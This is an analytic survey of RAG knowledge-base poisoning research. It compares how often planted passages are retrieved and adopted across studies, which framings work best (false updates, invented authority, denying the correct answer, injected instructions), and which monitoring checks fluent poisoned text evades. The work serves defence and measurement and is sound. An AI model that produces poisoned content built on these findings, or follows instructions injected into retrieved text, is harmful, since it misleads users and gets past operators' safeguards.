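A single item can reach almost every question if users all ask about the same few things. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that directs military drones and ground robots. An operator types an order, the system retrieves the three most similar rules from a list of 60, and a language model decides what each machine should do.

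The researchers planted one rule, which sends every machine to the same gate. It ranked in the top 3 for 17 of 20 orders, whereas a rule picked at random from the 61 would be expected there for only about 1 of the 20.

This attacker could write to the knowledge base and knew the embedding model, the categories of rules and the system's vocabulary. That vocabulary is small, and words such as "gate", "drone", "robot" and "perimeter" recur across all types of order. The planted rule contains many of them. An attacker targeting the retailer's customers would have a harder time finding words that occur in most of their questions.

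The small size of the knowledge base also helped the planted rule get retrieved. With so few rules to choose from, the system retrieves loosely related ones. For an order about an unknown vehicle approaching a gate, the highest-scoring rule was about how fast machines must respond to commands. The planted rule came third, with a similarity of 0.831 against 0.852 for the first. One more genuine rule with a score above 0.831 would have pushed it out of the retrieved results.

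Twenty orders is also a small sample. Even if they were typical of what operators ask, the true rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 95%.

When Solanki and colleagues planted five rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were planted, so the model received almost no genuine policy. Planting more, up to 20, made little further difference.

### Questions with nothing in common

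A single GASLITE passage reached 0% of the mixed questions in MS MARCO, while one aimed at a single subject reached 43% of the questions about it. With 100 passages, the share of mixed questions reached was between 5% and 20% for four of the nine models, higher for the two Contriever models and lower for the other three. Under E5, the 100 passages together reached 9.5%, or an average of about 0.1% each if no two reached the same question.

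Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested passages tuned on mixed questions against other collections of questions. The passages worked noticeably better on specialised collections, such as one about scientific claims, than on another broad mixture. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that an attacker can use a varied sample of questions to prepare for many narrower classes. An assistant that serves one specialised field could therefore be easier to attack with reused passages than a general search engine.

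In image search, by contrast, the engineered hub described earlier, from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, ranked first for about 85% of the 25,000 captions used as searches. The hub was one altered picture in a gallery of 5,000, and the attacker needed only 100 sample captions and a copy of the embedding model to make it.

One chunk of text should not be expected to do the same. The model in that experiment, ImageBind, places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, but in separate groups. No genuine picture was very close to any caption, and a caption's average similarity to its correct picture was only 0.311. The altered picture moved towards the centre of the captions and reached an average similarity of 0.392 with them, so it could beat the correct picture on most searches.

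In a text search, questions and documents are both text, and a relevant document can come much closer to a question than 0.311. When the researchers in the same paper searched with pictures instead of captions, which removed this gap between the two kinds of data, the altered picture ranked first for only 4% to 20% of searches, depending on the model. It was still in the top 10 for 67% to 91%, but that gallery held only 200 pictures.

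Text is also harder to adjust than a picture, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly without visibly changing the picture, but can change a sentence only by whole words or characters. These differences help explain why one picture reached 85% of the captions while one passage reached none of the mixed questions.

The picture experiments compared two ways of defining a class. The researchers grouped captions either by a shared word, such as "car", or by closeness in the embedding space, which might put captions about hiking and camping together. They then built pictures for each group using captions from a different dataset. The pictures ranked first for 18% to 67% of the captions in the word groups and 72% to 97% in the closeness groups.

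A shared word is evidently a poor guide to how much one item can cover. Ben-Tov and Sharif defined their subjects by a shared word, so "who played Cedric?" and "is Bellatrix related to Harry?" counted as the same class if both mentioned Harry Potter. Questions about how long customers have to return a purchase are more alike, so one passage might cover more of them than the GASLITE averages suggest, although we can't estimate the difference from an experiment on pictures.

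### Large sets of planted items

Some of the highest rates come from attacks that plant many texts. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniC-RAG*, planted 100 texts aimed at 500 questions on diverse topics. They divided the questions into groups of about five similar ones and tuned one text to each group. On average, 93.2% of the questions retrieved at least one planted text, in knowledge bases of 3.7 million to 47.8 million texts.

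Each text had to reach only about five questions, and the attacker knew all 500 in advance. Geng and colleagues also tried the same 100 texts on up to 2,000 questions and report success rates above 90%, or about 18 questions per text at 2,000. In another test with less even groups, two texts together reached 29 of their 54 questions.

On three of the four knowledge bases, the researchers' planted texts reached 84% to 94% of questions when similar questions were grouped together, compared with 61% to 72% when questions were grouped at random. A question counted as reached if a planted text appeared in its top 5 results. Similar groups did better, as expected from the argument about the centre of a set of questions.

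The methods' results differed little on the fourth knowledge base, which was built from the HotpotQA benchmark. Random groups reached 98.6% there. Even texts made by the *PoisonedRAG* method, each written for one question, reached many others. The researchers planted 100 of these texts for 100 of the 500 questions, and the system retrieved at least one of them for 346 questions, at least 246 of which were not targets. On the other three knowledge bases, the same method reached only 81 to 84 questions in total.

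All these tests used Contriever, the unusually vulnerable model. On HotpotQA, replacing it with either of two DPR models lowered the top-5 rate for the *UniC-RAG* texts from 99.6% to between 61% and 64%. The spread of the *PoisonedRAG* texts may therefore reflect Contriever's vulnerability more than a general property of text written for a single question.

The planted texts still worked fairly well when questions were reworded. When Geng and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every question, the top-5 rate changed by less than 5 percentage points on three knowledge bases. On the fourth, built from MS MARCO, it fell from 84% to 69%. An attacker who knows roughly what people ask can therefore miss some users because of unexpected wording, but seldom most of them.

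Li and colleagues needed no questions for their Black-Hole attack, but their attacker could write embeddings directly into the database. They filled each database with 100,000 genuine embeddings, divided them into 100 clusters and added about 1,000 malicious embeddings near the clusters' centres. With an exact search, 77% to 99.85% of questions had at least one malicious embedding in the top 10 results, and malicious embeddings took up 58% to 95% of all top-10 places.

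If 1,000 entries fill 95% of the places, each entry appears, on average, for just under 1% of questions. The attack reaches nearly everyone because it spreads planted entries across the whole database. When the researchers put all 1,000 at the overall centre instead, the entries filled only about 30% of the places.

Under Contriever, 100 malicious embeddings filled between 19% and 31% of the places in the search results, fewer than 1,000 did. Each one appeared for an average of 2% to 3% of questions, more than in the larger attack, where the embeddings partly competed with one another for places. Planting a tenth as many therefore reduces the damage by less than a factor of ten.

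Few attackers can write embeddings directly, but one could realistically do so by publishing a public dataset with precomputed embeddings that a company then downloads. The attacker would control both the text and the embeddings.

### Text that nobody tuned

The retailer's planted page is ordinary writing with a false number in it. Almost all the high rates above came from tuned text, and untuned text sometimes did badly in the same experiments.

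Geng and colleagues planted malicious instructions, not adapted to any question, that told the model to warn users it was out of date. None of the 500 questions retrieved them from any of the four knowledge bases. This is unsurprising, since a warning about an outdated model has no particular similarity to a question about history or geography.

Being on the right subject helped a planted chunk only a little. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted a plain opinion about each of their eight subjects. With seven of the nine models, none of these opinions appeared in the top 10 results for any unseen question. With the other two, they appeared for about 7% of unseen questions. In the test with the Harry Potter novels, the plain criticism of Harry appeared for 1 question out of 20.

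They also invented a brand of phone and planted ten copies of an advertisement for it in MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real brands. Some of those passages directly answered questions such as which phone has the best battery. None of the test questions retrieved the untuned advertisement, but tuned versions appeared in the top 10 for 76% of the questions.

The opinions and the advertisement were on the right subject but didn't answer the questions people asked. An opinion about Harry doesn't tell someone which actor played Cedric, and a collection of 8.8 million passages probably contains at least ten that suit that question better. The novels were a much smaller collection, but the application may have put the one-sentence opinion in a chunk of unrelated story.

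A false page about refund limits is different because it answers the question, though wrongly, and can score as highly as the true page.

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested an attack on programming assistants that look up example code before writing their own. They took examples that solved common programming tasks correctly, introduced a security flaw into each and added comments presenting the code as safe. They planted 85 of these alongside 12,053 genuine entries.

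All 85 examples appeared in the top 3 for their intended task after an embedding search and reranking. The attacker had no access to the system and didn't know which embedding model it used. The examples ranked highly because they still looked like solutions to the task. A flawed solution can apparently be retrieved without any tuning, and a false refund limit probably can too.

The 100% rate in *CodePoisonRAG* is weak evidence of how wide a class of questions one item can reach, because each example targeted a single task. The attacker also had to guess the tasks correctly. For the retailer, one page about refund limits would have to match many differently worded questions, and the 100% rate can't be used to estimate how many it would match.

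The drone experiment comes closer on that point. Solanki and colleagues wrote their rule in the system's common vocabulary and aimed it at all orders. But including every machine's name in a rule is a form of tuning, and it was unusually easy in a system with 60 rules.

The retailer could make its own estimate by counting how often the assistant retrieves the genuine refund page. If the assistant retrieves it for 60% of refund questions, a planted page with nearly the same wording should also reach roughly 60%, because changing 30 to 14 barely alters what the page is about. The estimate would be less reliable for a false page written in different words, and too high if the attacker's page were part of a longer document.

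### The measurements side by side

Each rate below is the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one planted item. When the attacker planted several items, the rate is for all of them together.

| Study | Items planted | Class of questions | Retrieval rate | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 1 tuned passage | One known question | 100%, first place | The question and the embedding model |
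| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 1 tuned passage | Unseen questions on one subject | 5% to 99.9%, top 10 | Sample questions and the embedding model |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 1 plain opinion | Unseen questions on one subject | 0% to 7%, top 10 | The subject |
| Solanki and colleagues | 1 rule among 60 genuine ones | 20 orders to one military system | 85%, top 3 | The embedding model, rule categories and vocabulary |
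| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 1 tuned passage | Unseen mixed questions | 0%, top 10 | Sample questions and the embedding model |
| *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* | 1 altered picture | 25,000 captions | 85%, first place | 100 sample captions and the embedding model |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 10 tuned passages | Unseen questions on one subject | 27% to 100%, top 10 | Sample questions and the embedding model |
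| Gadey and colleagues | 85 code examples | 85 anticipated tasks, one for each example | 100%, top 3 | The tasks |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | 100 tuned passages | Unseen mixed questions | 0.5% to 94%, top 10 | Sample questions and the embedding model |
| Geng and colleagues | 100 tuned texts | 500 known questions | 84% to 99.6%, top 5, with Contriever | The questions and the embedding model |
| Li and colleagues | About 1,000 embeddings | General questions to the database | 77% to 99.85%, top 10 | The stored embeddings, with direct write access |

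## How often does a retrieved chunk change the answer?

Retrieving the planted refund page only adds it to the prompt, and the model may still give the customer the correct answer of 30 days. The adoption rate, $s$, is the share of exposed interactions that become affected. In published tests it ranges from almost zero to above 90%, depending on what the chunk states, what else the system retrieved and which model is used.

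### Retrieved but ignored

A retrieved chunk can closely match a question without changing the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested an older attack that tunes random text until its embedding matches the target question. The resulting texts contained no claim for the model to repeat. The system retrieved them for at least 99% of the target questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 10% of those questions.

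The gap was smaller in Ben-Tov and Sharif's OpenWebUI test, which planted ten passages criticising Harry Potter. Of 20 questions, 13 (65%) retrieved at least one of these passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, GPT-4 rated their tone, and the researchers checked the ratings by hand. Seven of the 20 answers (35%) were negative about Harry, compared with none before the poisoning. If all seven came from the 13 exposed questions, the adoption rate was 7/13, or 54%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 29% and 77%.

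Most studies publish only an attack success rate, which is the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer. If the attack works only when the system retrieves the planted text, that rate is roughly $r \times s$, so

$$s \approx \frac{\text{attack success rate}}{r}$$

When $r$ is close to 1, the attack success rate is itself a fair estimate of $s$.

### One document for each question

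Three attacks, CorruptRAG, AuthChain and ToxicRAG, plant a single document for each target question. The attacker writes each document for its question, so the system usually retrieves it. The results therefore mostly reflect how often the model adopts the document's answer once it is retrieved. They don't show how many other questions would lead the system to retrieve the same document.

Zhang and colleagues proposed CorruptRAG, an attack whose text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. They tested it on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and gave the model five retrieved passages per question. The attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. A single *PoisonedRAG* text, which just asserts the wrong answer, succeeded on 48% to 83%.

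AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), relies on apparent authority. Its poisoned document covers every element of the question in a connected argument, attributes the wrong answer to a suitable institution, and gives a recent date. On the same three benchmarks, the system retrieved the document for 91% to 98% of questions, and six models gave the attacker's answer to 74% to 90% of questions. Dividing the second rate by the first for each benchmark gives an adoption rate of about 79% to 93% when the document is retrieved.

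Those questions had no prior conversation. When the researchers added three earlier rounds of related dialogue, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. They suspect the dialogue supplied evidence for the correct answer. A customer who has already been discussing the refund policy with the assistant may be a little safer for the same reason.

*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, presents the falsehood as a knowledge update. The poisoned document describes the old answer as once accepted, cites a made-up event that changed it, and names several organizations that supposedly agree. The attack's success rate ranged from 61% to 91% on four small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The knowledge bases were also small, with roughly 120 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA.

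On MS MARCO, where the knowledge base held about 9,100 genuine passages, the system retrieved a planted document for 66% of questions, and the models gave the attacker's answer to 61% to 63%. Most of the attack's failures were therefore retrieval failures, and when the system did retrieve a planted document, the models probably gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because the 66% includes questions for which the system retrieved a document planted for a different question.

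A planted text's content mattered more than its rank in these tests. On Natural Questions, a *PoisonedRAG* text ranked first for 90% of questions, and a ToxicRAG text ranked first for 47%. But the *PoisonedRAG* texts changed only 30% to 46% of the answers, while the ToxicRAG texts changed 86% to 91%.

The CorruptRAG and AuthChain results are old, since every model they tested dates from March 2025 or earlier. They have also been hard to reproduce. In 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a version of CorruptRAG against GPT-4o and got success rates of 36% to 57%, while the original paper reports 85% to 89% for the same version and model. Both teams used the same three benchmarks and gave the model five passages. The difference might come from the choice of questions, the prompt or the wording of the generated texts. A single published success rate is therefore a poor guide to $s$.

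### When the chunks disagree

The prompt may contain few genuine chunks that contradict the retailer's planted page. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

*One Shot Dominance* includes a controlled test of what happens as the number of genuine documents increases. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. They then mixed in unaltered documents, and made a second set of altered documents with added signs of authority. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer.

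| Model | Correct documents | Plain altered document | With signs of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 37.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 7.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

The plain altered document closely resembles the retailer's planted page, which is a normal policy page with one number changed. It had little influence on the answer once three quarters of the documents disagreed with it. Adding an endorsement from an institution and a recent date restored most of its influence.

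The 2.5% may understate the retailer's risk. GPT-4o almost certainly knew the answers to these questions already, but it has probably never learned this retailer's refund limit. For private information, a model has only the retrieved chunks to rely on, so it has no knowledge of its own that could contradict the planted page.

The attack succeeds even more often when the genuine supporting passages are missing from the prompt. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one *PoisonedRAG* passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and had Llama 3 8B answer them. The attacker's answer appeared in 10 of the 21 responses where the prompt still contained all the genuine supporting passages, and in 19 of the 22 where it contained none.

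Adding correct texts works better against some poisoned texts than others. When Zhang and colleagues added extra correct texts for Natural Questions, the success rate of a PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%, but that of a CorruptRAG text fell only from about 96% to about 80%. This is probably because the CorruptRAG text says the correct answer is outdated, which gives the model a reason to disregard every text that repeats it.

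Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, took such a text apart to see which elements mattered. Their tests used Natural Questions and Llama 3.1 8B:

- Asserting the wrong answer succeeded for 55% of questions.
- Acknowledging the old answer first raised that to 65%.
- Giving an invented reason for the change, without mentioning the old answer, gave 60%.
- Acknowledging the old answer and giving a reason gave 82%.

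Flatly denying the old answer and giving a reason reached 73%, not significantly different from 82%. Zhurekbay and colleagues likewise found that their attack lost 17 percentage points on average when they removed its denial of the correct answer. A false claim evidently works better when it openly addresses the correct answer, perhaps because the model will encounter that answer anyway, in another chunk or in its own memory.

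### Facts and instructions on newer models

Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the most recent comparison across commercial models. They planted one document per question, in five styles, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the range of success rates over the three benchmarks.

| What the planted document does | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
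|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the wrong answer | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% | 35–49% |
| Cites authorities for it | 38–67% | 57–72% | 29–47% | 36–49% |
| Presents it as an update | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% | 46–60% |
| Names and denies the correct answer | 41–61% | 62–77% | 31–44% | 48–60% |
| Injects it as a direct instruction | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% | 34–43% |

The choice of language model doesn't affect what the system retrieves, so the differences along each row come from how often each model adopts the retrieved text. Newer models were not reliably more resistant. Both GPT-5 models accepted false updates far more often than GPT-4o, possibly because preferring the latest information is usually right.

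How often a chunk changes the answer depends heavily on whether it states a fact or gives an instruction, and which works better varies by model. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction-style text almost every time. GPT-5.5 did so a little over half the time, and was more easily misled by an update. DeepSeek-V4-flash was least susceptible to the instructions on two of the three benchmarks. An attacker who doesn't know which model the retailer uses can't be sure which style will work best.

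Even these figures are a little out of date, because OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5. They are probably also too high, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained the attacker's answer, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it.

The operator's prompt can make the model much less likely to adopt a poisoned chunk's answer. On GPT-5.2, instructions to treat retrieved passages sceptically cut the success rates of all five attacks to between 13% and 37%. AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge, cut them to 12% or less. On DeepSeek-V4-flash, however, AstuteRAG left success rates of 26% to 62%, hardly better than no defence.

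AstuteRAG would probably do less for the retailer, because the model has no independent knowledge of the refund limit to check the page against. Telling a model to be careful can even make it more likely to accept the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of HotpotQA answers in which Llama 3 8B endorsed the attacker's answer rose from 35% to 61%.

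### What attack success rate leaves out

Dahal and Xiong scored the same answers in two ways. With one planted passage and no defence, 60 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's answer as a string. A second language model, used as a judge, classified only 35 of them as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain. On Natural Questions, 64 answers contained the string, 42 were classified as endorsing it, and 11 as uncertain. In a human check of 100 outputs, the judge's verdict matched the human one in 64 of the 69 endorsement decisions where the judge's verdict was definite.

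Much of the gap comes from answers that discuss the attacker's claim without accepting it. The researchers read 20 answers in which the string appeared only after they turned on a defence. In 14, the model questioned or rejected the planted evidence.

Some of the matches also had nothing to do with the attack. Before the researchers planted anything, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers already contained the attacker's target string, and only 46 of the 60 matches were new.

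Attack success rate also leaves out some harm. When asked which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand involves cattle worship, the system answered Govatsa Dwadashi. The correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker wanted Pongal, so the attack failed even though the answer was wrong. In other cases, the system replied that it didn't know.

If the planted page leads the assistant to say 20 days, or to say that it can't determine the limit, the page has changed the answer and affected the interaction, which matters to the retailer. An attack success rate counts both outcomes as failed attacks. It can therefore be lower than $s$, because it leaves out other wrong answers and refusals. It can also be higher, because it includes rejected claims and chance matches. The chunk doesn't cause every wrong answer, so to count these cases properly, a researcher has to run each question with and without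 the planted chunk and compare the answers.

Attack success rates are generally lower under stricter scoring. Zhao and colleagues repeated the earlier attacks on four open models, including Gemma 4 12B from 2026, and had a judge decide whether each answer endorsed the false claim. A version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 41% to 78% of questions, AuthChain on 28% to 75%, and a single *PoisonedRAG* text on 10% to 47%. Their own attack, which uses the acknowledgement and invented reason described above, succeeded on 24% to 82%.

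### How system settings affect adoption

The 432-configuration study by Pereira and colleagues, from June 2026, also tracked how two generating models used the retrieved text, recording correct answers, refusals and the attacker's answers separately. The planted texts stated a wrong answer in an encyclopedic tone and never mentioned the correct one.

The choice of model had the largest effect on attack success. On average, gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout. It also refused 8 points less often and gave the correct answer 9 points less often. Both models received the same passages, so the difference comes from how they used the passages. Part of Llama 4 Scout's advantage came from declining to answer, which protects customers from a false refund limit but doesn't help them find the real one.

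The retrieval method had the next largest effect. Compared with keyword search, embedding search lowered attack success by about 7 points, and a graph-based method, which follows links between documents, lowered it by about 14. These figures combine how often the planted text is retrieved with how often the model adopts it. A better retriever returns the planted text less often, and it may also return better genuine passages that compete with the planted text.

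Adding a second, clean copy of the knowledge base lowered attack success by about 4 points, and poisoning that copy too raised it by about 6. The retailer might see a similar drop if a clean policy page appeared on both its wiki and its public website.

The number of retrieved passages, $k$, had no simple effect on the answers, since a larger $k$ also brings in more genuine passages. Attack success often rose with $k$ when retrieval was weak, but this varied by benchmark. Refusals fell by about 5 points when $k$ rose from two to five. Chunk size and overlap had little effect on the answers, as with retrieval.

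### A range for the adoption rate

The evidence supports an adoption rate of about 30% to 90% for a chunk that directly answers the question in a system without special defences. For a plain false statement, the estimate is roughly 30% to 60%. Such statements succeeded for 30% to 66% of questions on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, and Dahal and Xiong's stricter count gave 35% and 42% on an older model. For a falsehood that the attacker presents as an update, the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

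Some results fall outside these limits. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain assertions were judged successful only 10% to 14% of the time on MS MARCO, while the ToxicRAG documents probably succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same benchmark. The rate should be lower when several genuine chunks contradict the planted one, when the model can already answer correctly without retrieval, or when the prompt makes the model more sceptical. It should be higher when the system retrieves no genuine chunk on the subject.

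The range also assumes that the false statement reaches the model intact, as it should on a page that fits in one chunk. It is less certain that the range holds for every question that retrieves the page, because nearly all these experiments measured adoption on questions that the attacker had written the document to answer. The planted refund page will also come up for looser questions, such as the one about the ill-fitting jacket, where the model may have no reason to mention a time limit. The OpenWebUI test is the only one here that used questions the passages weren't written to answer, and its 54% comes from just 13 exposed questions about a single character.

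For the retailer, 0.3 to 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of how often the planted page, once retrieved, changes the answer to a question that depends on the refund limit. If the system retrieves the page for 100 such questions, about 30 to 60 customers would get a changed answer.

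## Why does each retrieval look normal?

The customer with the three-week-old shoes asks about getting their money back. The system retrieves the planted page, and the assistant replies that the 14-day limit has passed. Nothing fails during this request. The attack happened earlier, when the page entered the knowledge base, and the retriever has worked correctly on bad data since then.

Suppose the retailer records everything it can about this one request.

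| Signal | Record for the shoes question | Why it is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A real customer on their own account | The attacker takes no part in the conversation |
| Permissions | The assistant read a page it is allowed to read | All customers' questions draw on the same pages |
| Latency | The usual response time | One more chunk barely changes the search |
| Errors | None | Every step finished |
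| Similarity scores | High for the planted page | The page is about refunds |
| Chunk text | A short, clear statement of a refund limit | Only the number is wrong |
| Answer | A polite and relevant refusal | It agrees with the retrieved text |
| Citation | A link to the planted page | The page does contain the claim |

Some products also flag attempts to manipulate the model. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants include a flag for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. That flag applies to the user's prompt, so a question about shoes should not trigger it.

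The citation may make matters worse, because a customer or auditor who follows the link will find a page that gives the limit as 14 days, just as the assistant said. Automatic quality scores have the same weakness. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAGAS and ARES, two frameworks for evaluating RAG systems, measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, not whether that text is trustworthy. The false refusal would therefore score well, and if the planted page were the only refund page in the prompt, an answer that gave the true limit would score worse.

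### Similarity scores

A high score for the planted page is normal, but a monitor could still raise an alarm if planted chunks scored noticeably higher than genuine ones. Solanki and colleagues, who planted one rule among the 60 in their military-policy system, list the three rules that it retrieved for two of the orders:

| Rank | "Secure all the gates" | Unknown vehicle at the west gate |
|---|---|---|
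| 1 | Planted, 0.8436 | Genuine, 0.8521 |
| 2 | Genuine, 0.8315 | Genuine, 0.8390 |
| 3 | Genuine, 0.8215 | Planted, 0.8310 |

For the order to secure the gates, the planted rule scored 0.8436 and the next legitimate rule scored 0.8315, a lead of 0.0121. That is about the size of an ordinary gap, since the two genuine rules below it are 0.0100 apart and the two at the top of the other order's list are 0.0131 apart. An upper limit on scores that excluded the planted rule would also exclude a genuine rule that scored higher than the planted rule did on either order. Two orders are only an illustration, but Solanki and colleagues wrote this rule to score highly on every order, and its scores still don't distinguish it from genuine rules.

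### Unusual wording and long vectors

Other checks examine the chunk itself. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and strings of unrelated words score high, so a filter can reject any chunk above a limit.

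A vector-length filter rejects chunks whose embeddings are unusually long. It is useful only for models that compare embeddings by dot product, because length doesn't affect cosine similarity.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both filters on their GASLITE passages, whose tuned part often reads as nonsense. They set each filter's limit at the highest value found among genuine passages, so that it would reject none of those. The perplexity filter, tested with the embedding model E5, and the length filter, tested with Contriever-MS, both caught the unadapted GASLITE passages. Both filters were less effective against passages adapted to evade them.

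How well the length filter works also depends on the embedding model. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on medical questions in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. They found that vector length exposed planted documents under Contriever but was not a reliable check in general. They suggest that Contriever is sensitive to a document's total length. If so, a planted document of normal length would also have a vector of normal length.

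Perplexity is an even weaker signal in the retailer's case. Suppose the planted page has 100 tokens and differs from the genuine policy in only one, the number of days. If the language model assigns "14" half the probability of "30", and the other probabilities stay the same, the page's perplexity rises by a factor of $2^{1/100}$, or about 0.7%. A filter strict enough to catch such a small change would also reject a large share of the genuine pages.

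Documents planted by a fluent attack can have lower perplexity than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports this for its attack, DEJA, on the public benchmark Natural Questions. Clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while planted ones averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. A standard deviation so much larger than the average means that a few clean documents have enormous perplexity, perhaps because they contain tables or lists. A filter for high perplexity would flag those documents and miss the planted ones.

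In FiQA, a collection of financial texts, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that rejects unusually clumsy text missed all of them. Reversing the filter to reject unusually fluent text would have removed some of the most reliable genuine passages.

Human readers don't do much better when the text is fluent. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents for suspiciousness, of which 150 were genuine and 150 came from each of three attacks. They flagged 83.3% of the documents from an older attack that produces disfluent text, 56.7% of the *PoisonedRAG* documents, and 14.7% of those from SilentRetrieval's own attack, which is designed to preserve meaning and fluency. A larger sample might still reveal a detectable difference between that attack's documents and genuine ones.

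These annotators were looking for suspicious documents, unlike a customer reading an answer. They also had 150 examples of each kind, whereas an employee of the retailer might see only one short page about refunds. Someone who knows the limit is 30 days would spot the error at once, but from knowing the policy, not from anything odd in the writing.

### Does the planted chunk stand out from the others?

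A planted chunk with an ordinary similarity score can still look odd next to the other chunks in the same prompt. Dahal and Xiong tested six detectors that examine the retrieved set as a whole. Three treat the chunks as a network and measure how they connect. The other three use only the similarity scores. One takes the lowest score in the set, another takes a gap between scores, and the third measures how widely the scores spread.

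To compare detectors without choosing an alarm threshold, the researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of poisoned cases a detector catches against the share of clean cases it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(A_{\text{poisoned}} > A_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A_{\text{poisoned}} = A_{\text{clean}})$$

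Here $A$ is the detector's anomaly score for a randomly chosen poisoned or clean case. An AUROC of 1 means every poisoned case scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the gap and dispersion detectors each reached 0.999. With five planted passages, they fell to 0.46.

Each detector also had a threshold, set using 500 clean questions to target a 1% false alarm rate. The table shows how many answers containing the attacker's target each detector would have stopped.

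| Benchmark | Planted passages | Gap detector | Dispersion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

The collapse occurred because the system retrieved five passages per question, and with five planted for each HotpotQA question, all five retrieved were planted. Their scores were similar, so there was no contrast to detect. Differences in how the system processed planted and genuine text don't explain the collapse, because it also occurred when Dahal and Xiong cut both kinds off at the same length and used cosine similarity.

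The anomaly was still present with five planted passages. The detector that used the lowest score in the set treated a low minimum as suspicious, but the poisoned set had the higher minimum in every comparison, so the detector's AUROC was 0.000. Reversing the rule would have separated the poisoned and clean sets perfectly. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse it because doing so after seeing the attack would have tuned the detector to that attack. An operator has to choose the rule's direction before knowing the attack, and one planted passage creates too much contrast while five create too little.

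These detectors did best when there was only one planted passage, as in the retailer's case. But the researchers tested them on *PoisonedRAG* passages, each written for the question that would retrieve it. Such a passage can score far above the genuine ones because genuine documents often aren't very close to the questions they answer. Xian and colleagues found that, under Contriever, the angle between a medical question and its five nearest textbook passages averaged about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.34.

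The planted refund page isn't tailored to the shoes question. If its wording is nearly the same as the genuine policy's, the two pages will have nearly the same score. Both may score well above the other retrieved chunks. But the genuine page would have done so before the attack, so any threshold set on clean questions already has to allow for that gap.

Another of Dahal and Xiong's experiments suggests that the signal may fade quickly. They planted passages meant to lead to the wrong answer only when combined with a genuine passage. In the 27 cases where the attacker's target appeared in the answer, the gap detector caught 10 and the dispersion detector caught 8. With a different embedding model, BGE, none of the six detectors caught any of 18 cases. These passages were still artificial, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how the detectors would handle an ordinary false page. Nobody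 seems to have tested them on falsehoods that people wrote without a target question in mind, so the near-perfect result shouldn't be assumed to apply there.

At a 1% false alarm rate, the retailer's 2,000 daily questions would produce about 20 false alarms. If 100 of those questions retrieved the planted page and the detector caught half of them, as it roughly did on Natural Questions, there would be 50 real alarms and 19 false ones, and staff would find the page quickly. If the detector flagged those 100 questions no more often than clean ones, there would be one real alarm among 20, and staff would have no way to tell which it was.

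### Distance from known clean documents

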